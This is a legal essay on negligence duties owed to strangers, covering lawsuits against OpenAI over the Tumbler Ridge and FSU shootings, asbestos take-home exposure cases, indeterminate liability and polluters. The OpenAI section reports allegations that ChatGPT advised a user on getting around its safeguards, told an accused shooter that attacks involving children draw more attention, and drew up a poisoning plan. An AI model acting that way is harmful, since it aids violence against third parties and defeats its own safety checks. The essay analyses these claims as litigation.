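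OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content, but had not told the police. The company said her messages did not reach its threshold of an imminent and credible risk, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She later returned to the service with a second account. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter regretting that the company had not alerted the authorities.

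Survivors and victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in the federal court for northern California. By September there were 37 claims, after 30 new plaintiffs joined (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September, and its attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). By November the total was 41, including a suit by the school district.

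The plaintiffs mainly allege that OpenAI stayed silent. They say that its safety system flagged the account for conversations about gun violence, and that two employees who reviewed it found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that the company's leaders rejected the recommendation. Mark Stacey, a plaintiff whose wife was among the victims, has relied on the duty to protect third parties that California imposes on psychotherapists.

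The plaintiffs also complain about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a report in the American magazine Mother Jones that the chatbot had advised her on getting around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. If the plaintiffs prove something like that, OpenAI will look more like the radio station in *Weirum* than a company that happened to overhear a threat.

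### OpenAI's arguments

OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*) and restated its position on 18 November. It argues that it had no duty to tell the police, and that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) also reports its argument that it should not have to meet the standard that therapists must meet when a patient makes a credible threat.

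OpenAI is right that the therapists' statute does not cover it. A duty could still exist, because the court in *Tarasoff* derived the therapist's duty from the general rule on special relationships, nine years before the statute. A judge could find a comparable relationship between a company and a user whose conversations it monitors and whose access it controls. Lior thinks the case for a duty is easier here in one respect, since a company owes its users weaker confidentiality than a therapist owes a patient. But a therapist has examined the patient and is trained to assess him, whereas a content reviewer usually has only the text.

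Even a therapist might have owed no duty on these facts. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. If that is right, the company could not have warned the school, and *Thompson* is a serious obstacle. The plaintiffs' best reply is that they wanted OpenAI to call the police, which it could have done without knowing the victim's name. But the county in *Thompson* could have done the same, and the court still found no duty. To get around that decision, the plaintiffs probably need to show that ChatGPT increased the danger, which under *Brown* would be a basis for a duty without any special relationship.

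Bachar's criteria would favour the plaintiffs more, if their allegations are true. A call would have taken OpenAI little effort, and nobody else had both the messages and the means of identifying the account. The parties would dispute certainty, since the plaintiffs say the reviewers saw a credible threat and the company says it did not meet the threshold. But Lior warns that violent talk is common online, so a duty to report threats across all users could produce many false alarms and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. It might also tempt them to stop looking so that they have nothing to report, although she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. She considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because the system had flagged the messages and people had read them.

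OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment gives "conversations with AI" the same free-speech protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). This argument answers complaints about the chatbot's replies better than complaints about the company's failure to call the police. A duty to call the police would compel the company to speak, which raises a separate constitutional question, but the rule for therapists already compels speech. On the replies, *Weirum* weighs against OpenAI if the chatbot urged or coached the shooter towards violence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech at all. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, published by the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises the judge's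 analysis as cursory. The *Garcia* ruling came at an early stage of the case and does not bind the California court.

OpenAI also contests the product-defect claims by arguing that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a tangible, static product. If the court agrees, the plaintiffs will lose strict liability, which would not require them to prove carelessness, and will depend more on showing a duty in negligence.

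So far the court has ruled only on public access to the conversations, not on duty. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of them secret. She allowed the parties to black out operational advice on making explosives and other weapons, and ordered them to file the rest by 8 December. According to CityNews, she called ChatGPT's responses to a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" a central issue in the cases.

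Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia and on a request by Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, to open the records. The move could affect the duty because Canadian courts have their own approach to omissions. The Supreme Court of Canada said in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) that a positive duty may arise when a defendant creates or controls a risk and invites others into it. The people at the school had not accepted any invitation from OpenAI, so a duty would not be easy to establish on this ground either.

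### Other victims who never used the chatbot

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, Tiru Chabba, has sued OpenAI over its chatbot's conversations with the accused, Phoenix Ikner. She alleges that ChatGPT told him a shooting would attract more attention if it involved children, and that it either failed to connect the warning signs or was never properly designed to recognise them (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In November it asked the court to dismiss the amended suits as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Joshi's claim goes beyond a failure to report, because she also alleges that the software should have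 noticed the danger without any human reviewer. Florida's attorney general has separately sued the company and opened a criminal investigation (Rinkerman, 2026).

The suit over the death of Suzanne Adams relies more on ChatGPT's alleged role in causing the killing than on any failure to warn her about the killer. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Her estate alleges in a California state court that ChatGPT's design made his mental illness worse and that ChatGPT failed to direct him to professional help. Soelberg's estate has brought a similar case in federal court. Courthouse News reports that Judge Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to halt the federal case in favour of the state one, and that both estates claim for defective design and for failure to warn about the product. The Adams estate therefore does not need *Tarasoff*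 if it can prove that the chatbot helped to cause the killing.

James Gates, who survived, alleges that ChatGPT drew up a plan for his wife to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her in April 2026 because the evidence was insufficient.

The closest parallel to *Tarasoff* may be an anonymous woman's suit against OpenAI that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) described in April. She says a ChatGPT user threatened to kill her, that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated his account but its employees restored it, and that the company never followed up. Police arrested him in January on charges that included making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. She says he is now due for release. If her account is accurate, *Thompson* should not bar her claim, because she was an identifiable victim. She can also argue that OpenAI increased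 the danger by restoring his account.

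## Asbestos carried home and duties to people a firm never dealt with

Asbestos made people ill who had never been inside a factory that used it. Workers who handled the material, or stood near those who did, carried the dust home on their clothes. A wife might be exposed by washing the clothes for years, or a daughter by hugging her father every evening. Lawyers call this take-home exposure. Decades later, some of these relatives developed mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos.

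The workers' relatives were legally strangers to the firm because they had no contract or dealings with it. But the firm was more than a bystander, since it had brought the asbestos into the plant and decided how people worked with it. In many states a worker cannot sue his employer for negligence, because workers' compensation pays him regardless of fault and replaces that claim. His relatives can sue if the employer owed them a duty. Relatives' claims made up only 2.1 per cent of asbestos filings in 2025, according to a survey by Ross and Crawford (2026), but about a dozen state supreme courts have had to decide in such cases whether creating a danger is enough to create a duty to a stranger.

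Some of these courts ask whether the firm should have foreseen that its conduct would endanger people like the claimant, while others ask whether the claimant had a recognised relationship with the firm.

### Courts that ask what the firm did

In *Olivo v. Owens-Illinois* (2006), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a claim against a workplace owner over the illness of Eleanor Olivo, a worker's wife. The danger to her was foreseeable because a worker's wife would ordinarily wash his clothes.

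The Tennessee Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Satterfield v. Breeding Insulation Co* (2008), a case about a worker's daughter. She was exposed in the 1970s and 1980s, when federal rules on carrying asbestos home already existed. The firm had neither followed them nor given a warning. The court adopted part of the Third Restatement's approach and looked at all of the firm's conduct, much as the judges in *Newton v. Ellis* had done with the unlit hole. Seen that way, the failure to warn was a careless part of an activity that spread asbestos. Justice Holder, who dissented in part, objected that under the Third Restatement a duty would generally exist whenever a claimant alleged that the defendant's conduct had harmed her.

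*Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016) combined two California cases. One claimant had often visited an uncle who worked with brakes containing asbestos, and the other had washed the clothes of her husband, a railway worker. A California statute requires everyone to take reasonable care for the safety of others, so the state's supreme court asked whether there was a good reason to exempt take-home exposure, and unanimously found none. Federal regulations of 1972 had required employers to provide showers and changing rooms, and the court thought that a "reasonably thoughtful person" using asbestos in the mid-1970s would have realised that workers could carry fibres home. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the court did not decide whether either defendant was liable, because the claimants still had to prove breach and causation.

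When foreseeability is part of duty, the date of the exposure can decide the case. A Texas appeals court overturned a jury's award to a woman who had washed her husband's work clothes in the 1950s, because the first study of exposure outside the workplace appeared in 1965. The Utah Supreme Court, in *Boynton v. Kennecott Utah Copper*, allowed a claim about exposure that began in 1961. It relied on a much older literature about poisons carried home on clothing and on the known dangers of asbestos. The Utah approach seems better, because an employer who knows that a dust is deadly and sticks to clothes can infer without a study that it can also harm the person who washes them.

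### Courts that ask for a relationship

New York's highest court took the other approach in 2005, in a case usually called *Holdampf*. A woman sued her husband's employer, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, over asbestos exposure between 1971 and 1996. The court held that foreseeability matters only after a judge has found a duty, and that a duty must come from a relationship, such as the one between employer and worker or landowner and visitor. The Port Authority had no such relationship with the wife and no control over what happened in her home.

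The Port Authority had also offered a laundry service, which the husband used only some of the time. That suggests the wife might have lost even if the Port Authority had owed her a duty. In 2021 a New York trial judge let a claim proceed against firms that had offered no such precautions, relying partly on that difference, although *Holdampf* remains the law in New York.

The Georgia Supreme Court also refused to recognise a duty in *CSX Transportation v. Williams* in 2005. It treated duty as a matter of public policy and held that an employer owes no duty to workers' relatives who neither worked at the plant nor encountered the asbestos there.

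Taken literally, this approach would mean that a driver owes no duty of care to passing pedestrians, because he has no relationship with them. Drivers do owe that duty, so a court that requires a relationship needs some way to explain it without also imposing a duty on the employer.

### *Quiroz v. Alcoa*

The Arizona Supreme Court attempted such an explanation most fully in *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018). Ernest Quiroz lived with his father as a child, from 1952 to 1970, while his father worked at a Reynolds Metal plant. Ernest died of mesothelioma in 2014. His family alleged that Reynolds had failed to warn his father about carrying asbestos home or to give him safety equipment. The court ruled for the company, five to two.

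Justice Gould, writing for the majority, began with the rule that courts do not presume a duty, so the claimant must establish one in every negligence case. The family could not rely on foreseeability to establish it, because the same court had limited foreseeability to breach and causation in *Gipson v. Kasey* (2007). The court had reasoned that whether a defendant could foresee a particular injury depends on the facts, which are for the jury to decide.

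That left only two sources of duty in Arizona: relationships that the common law recognises, and public policy, which the court finds mainly in statutes. Reynolds owed a duty to the father as his employer. The son was neither an employee nor a visitor, and his family cited no statute that protected him. Gould accepted that strangers, such as drivers, often owe each other duties, but he traced drivers' duties to traffic laws. Congress passed several laws on asbestos after 1970, when Quiroz's exposure ended, and the court left open whether those laws could create a duty in a later case.

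The family also relied on section 7 of the Third Restatement, under which a person whose conduct creates a risk ordinarily owes a duty. The Arizona Supreme Court's majority rejected it because almost any conduct could qualify, citing the drafters' own examples, such as giving a drink to an adult guest or opening a business in a high-crime area. The drafters had also suggested asking whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had never existed. Under that test, nearly every defendant creates a risk, and the line between section 7 and section 37, which covers people who have not created one, becomes "illusory". Gould added that section 7 would protect even people whom the defendant could not have foreseen harming. By his count, only Iowa and Nebraska had adopted it.

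Chief Justice Bales and Vice Chief Justice Pelander dissented. According to the majority, they thought Arizona law already required landowners to take care towards anyone injured by their "risk-creating conduct", even away from the property. They cited a 1954 case on the duty of "fellow-citizens" not to harm one another, and a 1969 case about a canal-side tree that fell on a passing car. They also relied on sections of the Second Restatement about dangers that spread from land. The majority answered that these authorities depended on foreseeability and so could not create a duty after *Gipson*. It also said the dissenters read them as rules about negligence and liability, which in Gould's view merged duty with the other parts of the claim.

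The majority's criticism of section 7 has merit and resembles Stapleton's worry about the section's breadth. But the majority's own approach leaves a strange gap. Gould wrote that *Gipson* had not narrowed the circumstances in which a person may be liable for negligence, but before *Gipson* the Quiroz family could at least have argued that a worker's child was a foreseeable victim. Afterwards, a firm that physically harmed a stranger owed him no duty unless a statute or a recognised relationship created one.

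The gap also affects the duty to warn. Unlike Delaware's courts, Arizona's may not be able to fall back on section 321 of the Second Restatement. An appeal court held in 2015 that the section conflicts with state law so far as it bases duty on foreseeability, and the majority cited that ruling to support its own reasoning. The truck crews in *Montgomery* would probably still owe a duty in Arizona, but only because the majority recognised a public policy of safe passage on the highway. It explained the fallen-tree case in the same way. That policy does not cover a person who creates a similar danger away from the highway.

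### "Failing to warn" or "creating the exposure"

Whether a take-home claim succeeds can depend on how the court describes the events. The clearest example is Delaware, whose Supreme Court changed its mind within a decade. In 2009 it decided *Riedel v. ICI Americas*, in which it also declined to adopt the Third Restatement. Lillian Riedel had washed her husband's clothes during his 28 years at ICI. At trial she complained that the company had neither stopped him taking asbestos home nor warned the couple. The court classed this as nonfeasance, so she needed a special relationship with ICI, and her only evidence of one was a company newsletter with safety tips for employees' families. On appeal she argued that ICI had actively released the asbestos, but the court said she had raised this too late.

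To avoid that mistake, Patricia Price asked to amend her claim against DuPont to allege that the company's own orders had caused the fibres to escape. In 2011 a majority of the court refused, because the underlying conduct was the same as in *Riedel* and "no amount of semantics" could turn nonfeasance into misfeasance. The dissent replied that DuPont had acted by releasing asbestos in the workplace, and that listing the precautions it had failed to take did not turn the release into an omission.

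The dissent's view prevailed in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Ramsey v. Georgia Southern University Advanced Development Center* (2018). Dorothy Ramsey regularly washed the uniform of her husband, who handled asbestos products at work from 1967 to 1979, and she died of lung cancer in 2015. She had sued the suppliers, not the employer. The suppliers argued that if the employer, which controlled the work, owed her no duty, more distant firms could hardly owe her one. Chief Justice Strine agreed that it would be hard to justify holding only the suppliers liable, so he overruled the earlier decisions that protected employers.

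Strine explained the difference between nonfeasance and misfeasance with a "please kick me" sign. Someone who notices the sign on a stranger's back and says nothing may have committed only nonfeasance. If he put the sign there himself and then lets the stranger walk past a crowd in heavy boots, he has committed misfeasance. Similarly, the employer's silence was blameworthy because it had created the exposure by causing the dust to cover the clothes. Strine relied on the Second Restatement, so he didn't need section 7 of the Third.

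Virginia's highest court reasoned similarly later that year, rejecting an argument that there could be no duty because employees had carried the dust away. Senior Justice Millette thought this made no real difference. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, he compared asbestos that predictably leaves a property to straying livestock.

Delaware's ruling also makes the duty easier to perform. Ramsey had argued that the suppliers had to warn her personally, but Strine rejected this because no firm could be expected to find out who did the washing in each household. A supplier can normally discharge its duty by giving the employer adequate warnings and safe laundering instructions, and the employer can then either deal with the dust at the plant or pass the instructions on to its workers. The firms therefore owe a duty to whoever washes the clothes without having to identify or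 contact them. By contrast, the judges in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* had treated the lack of a named victim as a reason for finding no duty.

### Why Kesner stopped at the household

Foreseeability explains why a worker's wife should have a claim, but it does not clearly exclude his friends or the people who share his car. In *Kesner* the California Supreme Court therefore limited the duty to members of the worker's household, meaning people who live with him and so have close and sustained contact with him over a significant time. This limit depends on the victim's relationship with the worker, and the victim still needs no recognised relationship with the firm.

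The household rule is a simple substitute for measuring exposure. It avoids trials about how often somebody visited, but it sometimes excludes people who had as much contact as a relative would. In *Petitpas v. Ford Motor Co* (2017), a woman had handled her future husband's work clothes before they lived together. A California appeal court rejected that part of her claim because she had been only his girlfriend at the time. It refused to consider whether her contact had been similar to a household member's, since the state's supreme court had drawn a firm line in *Kesner* to avoid that inquiry. The rule could have defeated the nephew's claim in *Kesner* too, and the supreme court left the lower courts to decide whether he had belonged to his uncle's household.

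New Jersey's Supreme Court gave a different answer on similar facts in *Schwartz v. Accuratus* (2016), which concerned beryllium, another toxic material. Before she married her boyfriend, the claimant had often visited his apartment and helped with the laundry. The court refused to restrict *Olivo* to spouses and told judges to consider the risk, its foreseeability and fairness in each case. This approach is fairer to frequent visitors, but a firm cannot know in advance how far its duty extends. In Louisiana, a federal judge let a grocery worker sue a nearby chemical plant because he had cleaned up after its employees ate lunch in the shop.

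Even in California, employers do not always owe a duty to people who live with their workers. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the state's supreme court held that employers owe no duty to prevent workers from carrying COVID-19 home. It accepted that infection of workers' families was foreseeable, but found that the burden on employers and society would be intolerable. In a 2024 asbestos case, a California appeal court held that the household limit did not bar a man who had not lived with his brother, a pipe worker, from suing a manufacturer in strict liability, where duty is irrelevant. In June 2025, Legal Newsline reported, the District of Columbia's highest court asked Maryland's highest court whether a household member must prove duty in a strict-liability claim for defective design.

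### The split in 2026

*California's latest litigation invitation* (Cutting, 2017) reported that most courts that had considered the question had refused to recognise a duty to people exposed at home. The balance has since shifted. In the rulings that Ross and Crawford list, the highest courts of California, Delaware, Kentucky, New Jersey, Tennessee, Utah and Virginia have accepted that employers or workplace owners can owe such a duty, while those of Arizona, Georgia, Iowa, Michigan, New York and North Dakota have refused to find one. Statutes in Ohio and Kansas bar claims against workplace owners over exposure away from the workplace.

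The courts' reasons do not divide as neatly as their results. North Dakota's court thought the claimant would lose under either approach. Adopting the Third Restatement does not guarantee that a stranger will have a claim. Iowa's court adopted section 7 in 2009 and in the same year held that two companies owed no duty to the wife of a contractor's employee, because such a duty would expand liability too far.

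On 19 March 2026, Kentucky joined the states that recognise such a duty. Vickie Williams had lived from about the age of six with her adoptive father, who worked for the electrical manufacturer Square D. She hugged him daily and helped to wash his clothes. She was diagnosed with mesothelioma in 2016 and died of it about a year later. A trial judge dismissed the claims against Square D and its supplier, Union Carbide, describing her as the bystander of a bystander. In *Schneider Electric USA, Inc. v. Williams*, a majority of the Kentucky Supreme Court allowed the claims to continue. It held that the duty depended on whether harm from the firms' own conduct was foreseeable, and it refused to require a special relationship. It limited its analysis to household members who had regular, repeated and close contact over an extended period. The court also refused to follow a federal appeal court's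 2009 prediction that Kentucky would not recognise a duty on comparable facts.

The Kentucky judges described duty as a question of law, but they left foreseeability to a jury because the experts disagreed about what firms knew and witnesses disagreed about how often Williams's father had been near the dust. Arizona's court removed foreseeability from duty to end this confusion between the roles of judge and jury. Kentucky's approach makes it harder for a firm to end a case early, but it gives the family a chance to prove what the firm should have known.

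## Indeterminate liability and very large endangered classes

In *Kesner*, the California Supreme Court limited the duty to household members partly to keep down the number of claimants. When a danger threatens a whole city, courts sometimes go further and deny any duty because there are so many possible claimants. They call the problem indeterminate liability, meaning liability to so many people, or of such uncertain extent, that a court refuses to impose it. American judges usually trace the idea to Benjamin Cardozo, New York's chief judge, who was writing in a case about an audit.

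### Amount, time and class

In February 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern & Co, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 copies. It listed Stern's net worth as just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent, and its books included about $706,000 of fictitious sales that a careful look at the invoices would have exposed. A finance company called Ultramares, which had never lent to Stern before, insisted on seeing a certified balance sheet and then made a series of loans. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925. Ultramares sued the accountants for the money it had lost, and a jury awarded it $187,576.

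Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but held that the accountants had owed Ultramares no duty of care. Otherwise, he wrote, a thoughtless slip might expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he ordered a new trial on whether they had committed fraud by certifying as fact something they had never checked.

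The phrase combines three separate worries:

- Amount: the damages would depend on how much other people chose to lend Stern, which had nothing to do with the size of the audit or the accountants' fee.
- Time: lenders could go on relying on the certificate long after the accountants had finished. Ultramares made its last loans about ten months later.
- Class: the accountants knew that Stern would show the copies to banks and other creditors, but not to which ones or how many.

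None of these worries is simply about large numbers. Ultramares was a single claimant, and the jury had calculated its loss to the cent.

Courts accept uncertainty about amount and time in ordinary injury cases. A careless driver does not know whether the pedestrian he hits is a surgeon or a pensioner, but her lost earnings affect how much he pays. Courts have also held asbestos firms liable for exposure that caused cancer decades later. Uncertainty about the class is therefore the most distinctive part of Cardozo's warning.

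Cardozo also distinguished the accountants, who had released only words, from people who create physical dangers. He said that someone who launches "a force or instrument of harm" must keep it within bounds, though he left open whether that duty covered damage to property as well as injury to people. Lawyers who quote his warning in defence of someone who created a physical hazard are therefore using it outside the context in which he gave it.

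### Fire and darkness in New York

The idea of launching a harmful force came from Cardozo (1928), in *Moch Co. v Rensselaer Water Co*. A water company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer to supply its fire hydrants for $42.50 a year each. A building caught fire, and the company allegedly failed to provide enough water pressure after learning of the fire. The fire spread and destroyed Moch's warehouse, so the loss was physical damage to property.

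Cardozo rejected the claim partly because of the "crushing burden" of liability. If the water company had to pay Moch, it would also have to pay when a fire destroyed the whole city, and nobody would accept that risk for such a small fee. But he also relied on the distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance. The company had not started the fire, and its failure to supply water was "at most the denial of a benefit". A defendant who did start a fire cannot rely on that part of the reasoning.

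New York had another rule that did help him. At that time, a person who carelessly set fire to a building had to pay its owner, but not the owners of other buildings to which the fire spread. Cardozo described this rule as settled, "whether wisely or unwisely". It shows that courts have sometimes used a fairly arbitrary line to limit what the creator of a physical danger must pay, without denying that he owed anybody a duty.

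Kaye (1985), in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, applied the argument about numbers to a personal injury. On 13 July 1977 Consolidated Edison's system failed, leaving most of New York City without electricity for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, aged 77, had no running water because an electric pump supplied his flat in Queens. On the second day he went to the basement for water, fell on the dark, defective stairs, and was hurt. His own contract with the company covered his flat, but the landlord's covered the stairs.

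Although a jury in an earlier case about the same blackout had found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent, the court held, by five votes to two, that the company owed Strauss no duty on the stairs. Strauss argued that the tenants of a building are a small and known group. Judge Kaye replied that their guests, people making deliveries, shoppers and office workers would then have equally good claims. She saw no rational place to draw the line beyond the company's contracts, and thought that courts must keep liability within controllable limits.

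In dissent, Judge Meyer objected that the majority had assumed, without proof, that liability would cripple the company. The company might have been able to cover the cost by raising its rates or reducing its shareholders' return. Meyer accepted that a judge, not a jury, should decide duty, but he wanted Consolidated Edison to show the judge that its likely liability would be catastrophic. He found it perverse that a grossly negligent company should have less responsibility because it had injured more people.

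Meyer's argument is more convincing. The majority's rule still left Consolidated Edison potentially liable to millions of customers, and an obvious alternative was to limit liability to people physically injured because of the darkness. New York courts still follow the majority. The New York Appellate Digest (2015) reports an appeal court's decision that Consolidated Edison owed no duty to a man who fell in a shared area of his apartment building during a power cut, even though he was a shareholder in the cooperative that owned the building.

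### Income lost after an accident

On 7 December 1997 part of a 39-storey office tower in midtown Manhattan collapsed, and more than a dozen blocks closed for several weeks. Nearby businesses sued for lost income. A similar claim followed an accident at a tower under construction in Times Square. According to FindLaw, it sought compensation for economic harm and proposed to include residents forced out of their homes as well as businesses that had to close.

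Kaye, by then chief judge, decided these cases together in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods, Inc. v. Finlandia Center, Inc.* (2001), describing the claimants' only injury as lost income. The court refused to make a landowner protect a whole neighbourhood against purely economic losses, but kept the duty to people who suffered personal injury or property damage. Kaye's court had not drawn this line in *Strauss*. New York's judges still disagree about how to apply the rule. In *1992 Third Realty LLC v Third Ave NY Realty LLC* (2026), an appeal court reversed a ruling that had let a developer recover purely economic damages from a neighbouring landowner.

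California followed the same approach after a much larger accident. From October 2015 to February 2016, about 100,000 tons of natural gas escaped from an underground storage facility near Porter Ranch, a Los Angeles suburb of some 30,000 people. Residents complained of headaches and breathing problems, and about 15,000 people moved away temporarily. Businesses within five miles, including a martial arts school and a day care, sued the gas company for lost income. None claimed injury or property damage.

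The trial judge allowed the claim, reasoning that companies will spend too little on preventing accidents if they do not pay the full cost. Cuéllar (2019), in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, rejected the claim for a unanimous court. He could see no reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles from the leak and refuse one 5.1 miles away with the same losses. More distant firms that supplied Porter Ranch had also lost money, as perhaps had employees who lived elsewhere. Cuéllar did not think the evacuation zone would work as a boundary, because the gas company had extended its relocation programme beyond the original five miles during the leak.

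He also feared that such a boundary would encourage secrecy. If a company had to pay for all the business lost in an evacuation zone, it would have a reason to keep the zone small, perhaps by withholding information from officials. A company liable only for physical harm has a reason to encourage a wide evacuation.

Courts could instead protect a smaller class, as New Jersey's highest court did in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), after a railway fire closed an airport terminal for twelve hours. It allowed claims for lost income by an "identifiable class", meaning people whose presence, approximate numbers and type of loss the defendant had particular reason to expect. In the California litigation, a separate opinion in *S. Cal. Gas Co. v. Superior Court of L. A. Cnty* similarly suggested that the company might owe a duty to some businesses that depended especially on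 the area. Cuéllar noted that other courts had almost unanimously avoided the New Jersey test. His own court called the prevailing rule "least-worst", according to Horvitz & Levy (2019), a law firm that had filed a brief in the case.

Cuéllar wrote that the gas company "of course" had a duty to protect people and property, although tens of thousands of people lived near the leak. He declined to say whether the same difficulties in drawing a line would arise in cyberspace.

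### Covid carried home

*Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) is more troublesome, because the claimant suffered serious physical harm and belonged to a clearly defined class. Robert Kuciemba worked on a San Francisco building site in 2020. He and his wife, Corby, alleged that his employer broke local health rules by moving workers there from another site where they might have been exposed to Covid. He caught the virus and passed it to Corby, who spent several weeks in hospital and at one point needed a respirator to stay alive.

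As in *Kesner*, the state's supreme court had to decide whether to make an exception to the general duty of care. It made one, mainly because of the likely consequences of a duty, even though the infections were foreseeable. The household limit from *Kesner* would have done little to narrow liability, because nearly every employer had workers who could catch Covid, and their households contained millions of people. Some employers might have closed or cut essential services to avoid liability. Employers also had limited control over what workers did outside work, where many people caught the virus. The court therefore expected a flood of claims that would be hard to prove and hard to dismiss early.

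*Kuciemba* is the best authority for denying a duty because a class is too large, even when its members are easy to identify, as the people who live with a worker usually are. But the court also reasoned that the employer had not introduced the virus, whereas an asbestos firm introduces asbestos into its plant, and that a wife who fell ill often could not show where the infection came from.

### Whether size is the real reason

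Suppose a factory carelessly poisons a town's water and ten thousand people fall ill. Courts would not normally treat the number of victims as a reason to deny that the factory owed them a duty. Doing so would favor defendants who harm more people.

The poisoned residents are a large but determinate class, because whether someone drank the water and became ill can be established, even if it takes a trial. By contrast, almost anyone who trades with the town may lose money if it closes, and so may the people who trade with them. The factory does not need to know its victims' names in advance for the class to be determinate, and neither did the truck driver in *Pender*.

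Physical harm is therefore usually self-limiting in a way that financial harm is not. Cuéllar cites an opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeal judge, pointed out that a typical accident foreseeably costs far more people money than it physically injures. An oil spill damages some property, but it also affects ships that cannot enter the harbour, the marina's suppliers and the suppliers' own suppliers.

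Insurance provides another argument for limiting liability. A federal appeal court, refusing claims for lost income after a chemical spill, said that insurers could not sensibly price a company's cover for losses of unknown extent, whereas each business knew its own income and could insure it. This argument is much weaker for bodily injury. Health insurance may pay a victim's hospital bills, but it does not restore her health, and many people cannot insure their earnings. In a case like *Strauss*, the electricity company could probably spread the cost of injuries more easily than an elderly man could bear it.

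Ruinous liability is a more serious concern, especially if a company provides something that people need, such as power. But courts often assume ruin without evidence, as Meyer complained. Even when the danger is real, it is a better reason to limit damages than to deny a duty. A legislature can set such a limit and still require compensation, as Congress did for nuclear accidents in 1957. If a court denies the duty, the victims receive nothing, and the company has less reason to be careful.

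The burden on courts depends less on the number of claimants than on how difficult each claim is to prove. If one explosion injures a thousand people, a court can decide once whether the company was careless and then consider each person's injuries. In *Kuciemba*, every family's claim would have needed its own inquiry into where the infection came from. That difficulty is a reasonable ground for caution about dangers that are already everywhere, but it hardly arises when a hazard has one known source.

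### A duty to tell everyone

Most of these arguments concern compensating people rather than warning them. Compensation costs more as the number of victims grows, but the cost of a public notice hardly rises. A $50,000 notice that reached everyone at risk would cost 50 cents per person for a class of 100,000 and 5 cents per person for a class of a million. If one person in a hundred suffered an injury worth $100,000, damages would rise from $100 million for the smaller class to $1 billion for the larger. A larger class therefore strengthens the case for a notice.

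A notice may also frighten people needlessly or damage a business, and the judges in *Thompson* doubted that parents would pay much attention to general warnings. But these are objections to particular warnings, and none shows that a duty to warn becomes impossible merely because many people need the warning.

In practice, a duty to warn is hard to separate from a duty to compensate. If a court recognises a duty to warn and a company breaches it, the company must normally compensate everyone whom a warning would have saved. A company that failed to warn a million people could therefore owe damages to many of them. The fact that the duty only required a warning would not do much to reassure a defendant who fears indeterminate liability.

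A company that knows about a danger can cheaply avoid liability for failing to warn by publishing an adequate notice, although it might still have to pay if it had been careless in creating the danger. The accountants in *Ultramares*, by contrast, could not be sure of avoiding every careless slip, however hard they tried. Claimants would also have to prove that a notice would have reached them and changed what they did. This would reduce the number who could recover, but it would bring back some of the burden on courts, because a judge might have to decide that question for thousands of people.

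Legislatures can more cleanly separate a duty to warn from liability in damages. From January 2021 a California statute required employers to tell workers, but not their families, within one business day of a possible exposure to Covid at work, and the state's workplace safety regulator enforced it. In 2023 the state's supreme court refused to let a worker's wife claim damages for Covid carried home. A court has less freedom, because a duty in negligence normally carries liability in damages. It can order someone to give a warning before any harm occurs, but only if somebody asks, and people who don't know about a danger cannot ask.

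## Polluters and the neighbours of contaminated sites

Groundwater pollution is the closest established parallel to the case of a firm that creates a continuing hazard to thousands of strangers. A factory's neighbours are not its workers or customers, and most have never dealt with it. After a leak stops, the chemical can keep moving through soil into wells for years. Neighbours often cannot see, smell or taste it. The firm may know what it released, while the people drinking the water have no reason to test it.

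A polluter may have to compensate its neighbours for the contamination itself. They can sue for trespass if the contaminant enters their land, for nuisance if it interferes with their use of the land, or for negligence. Some states also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. A separate duty to warn matters most if the release was blameless, or if people kept drinking contaminated water after the polluter knew about the contamination.

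### Rulings on the duty to warn

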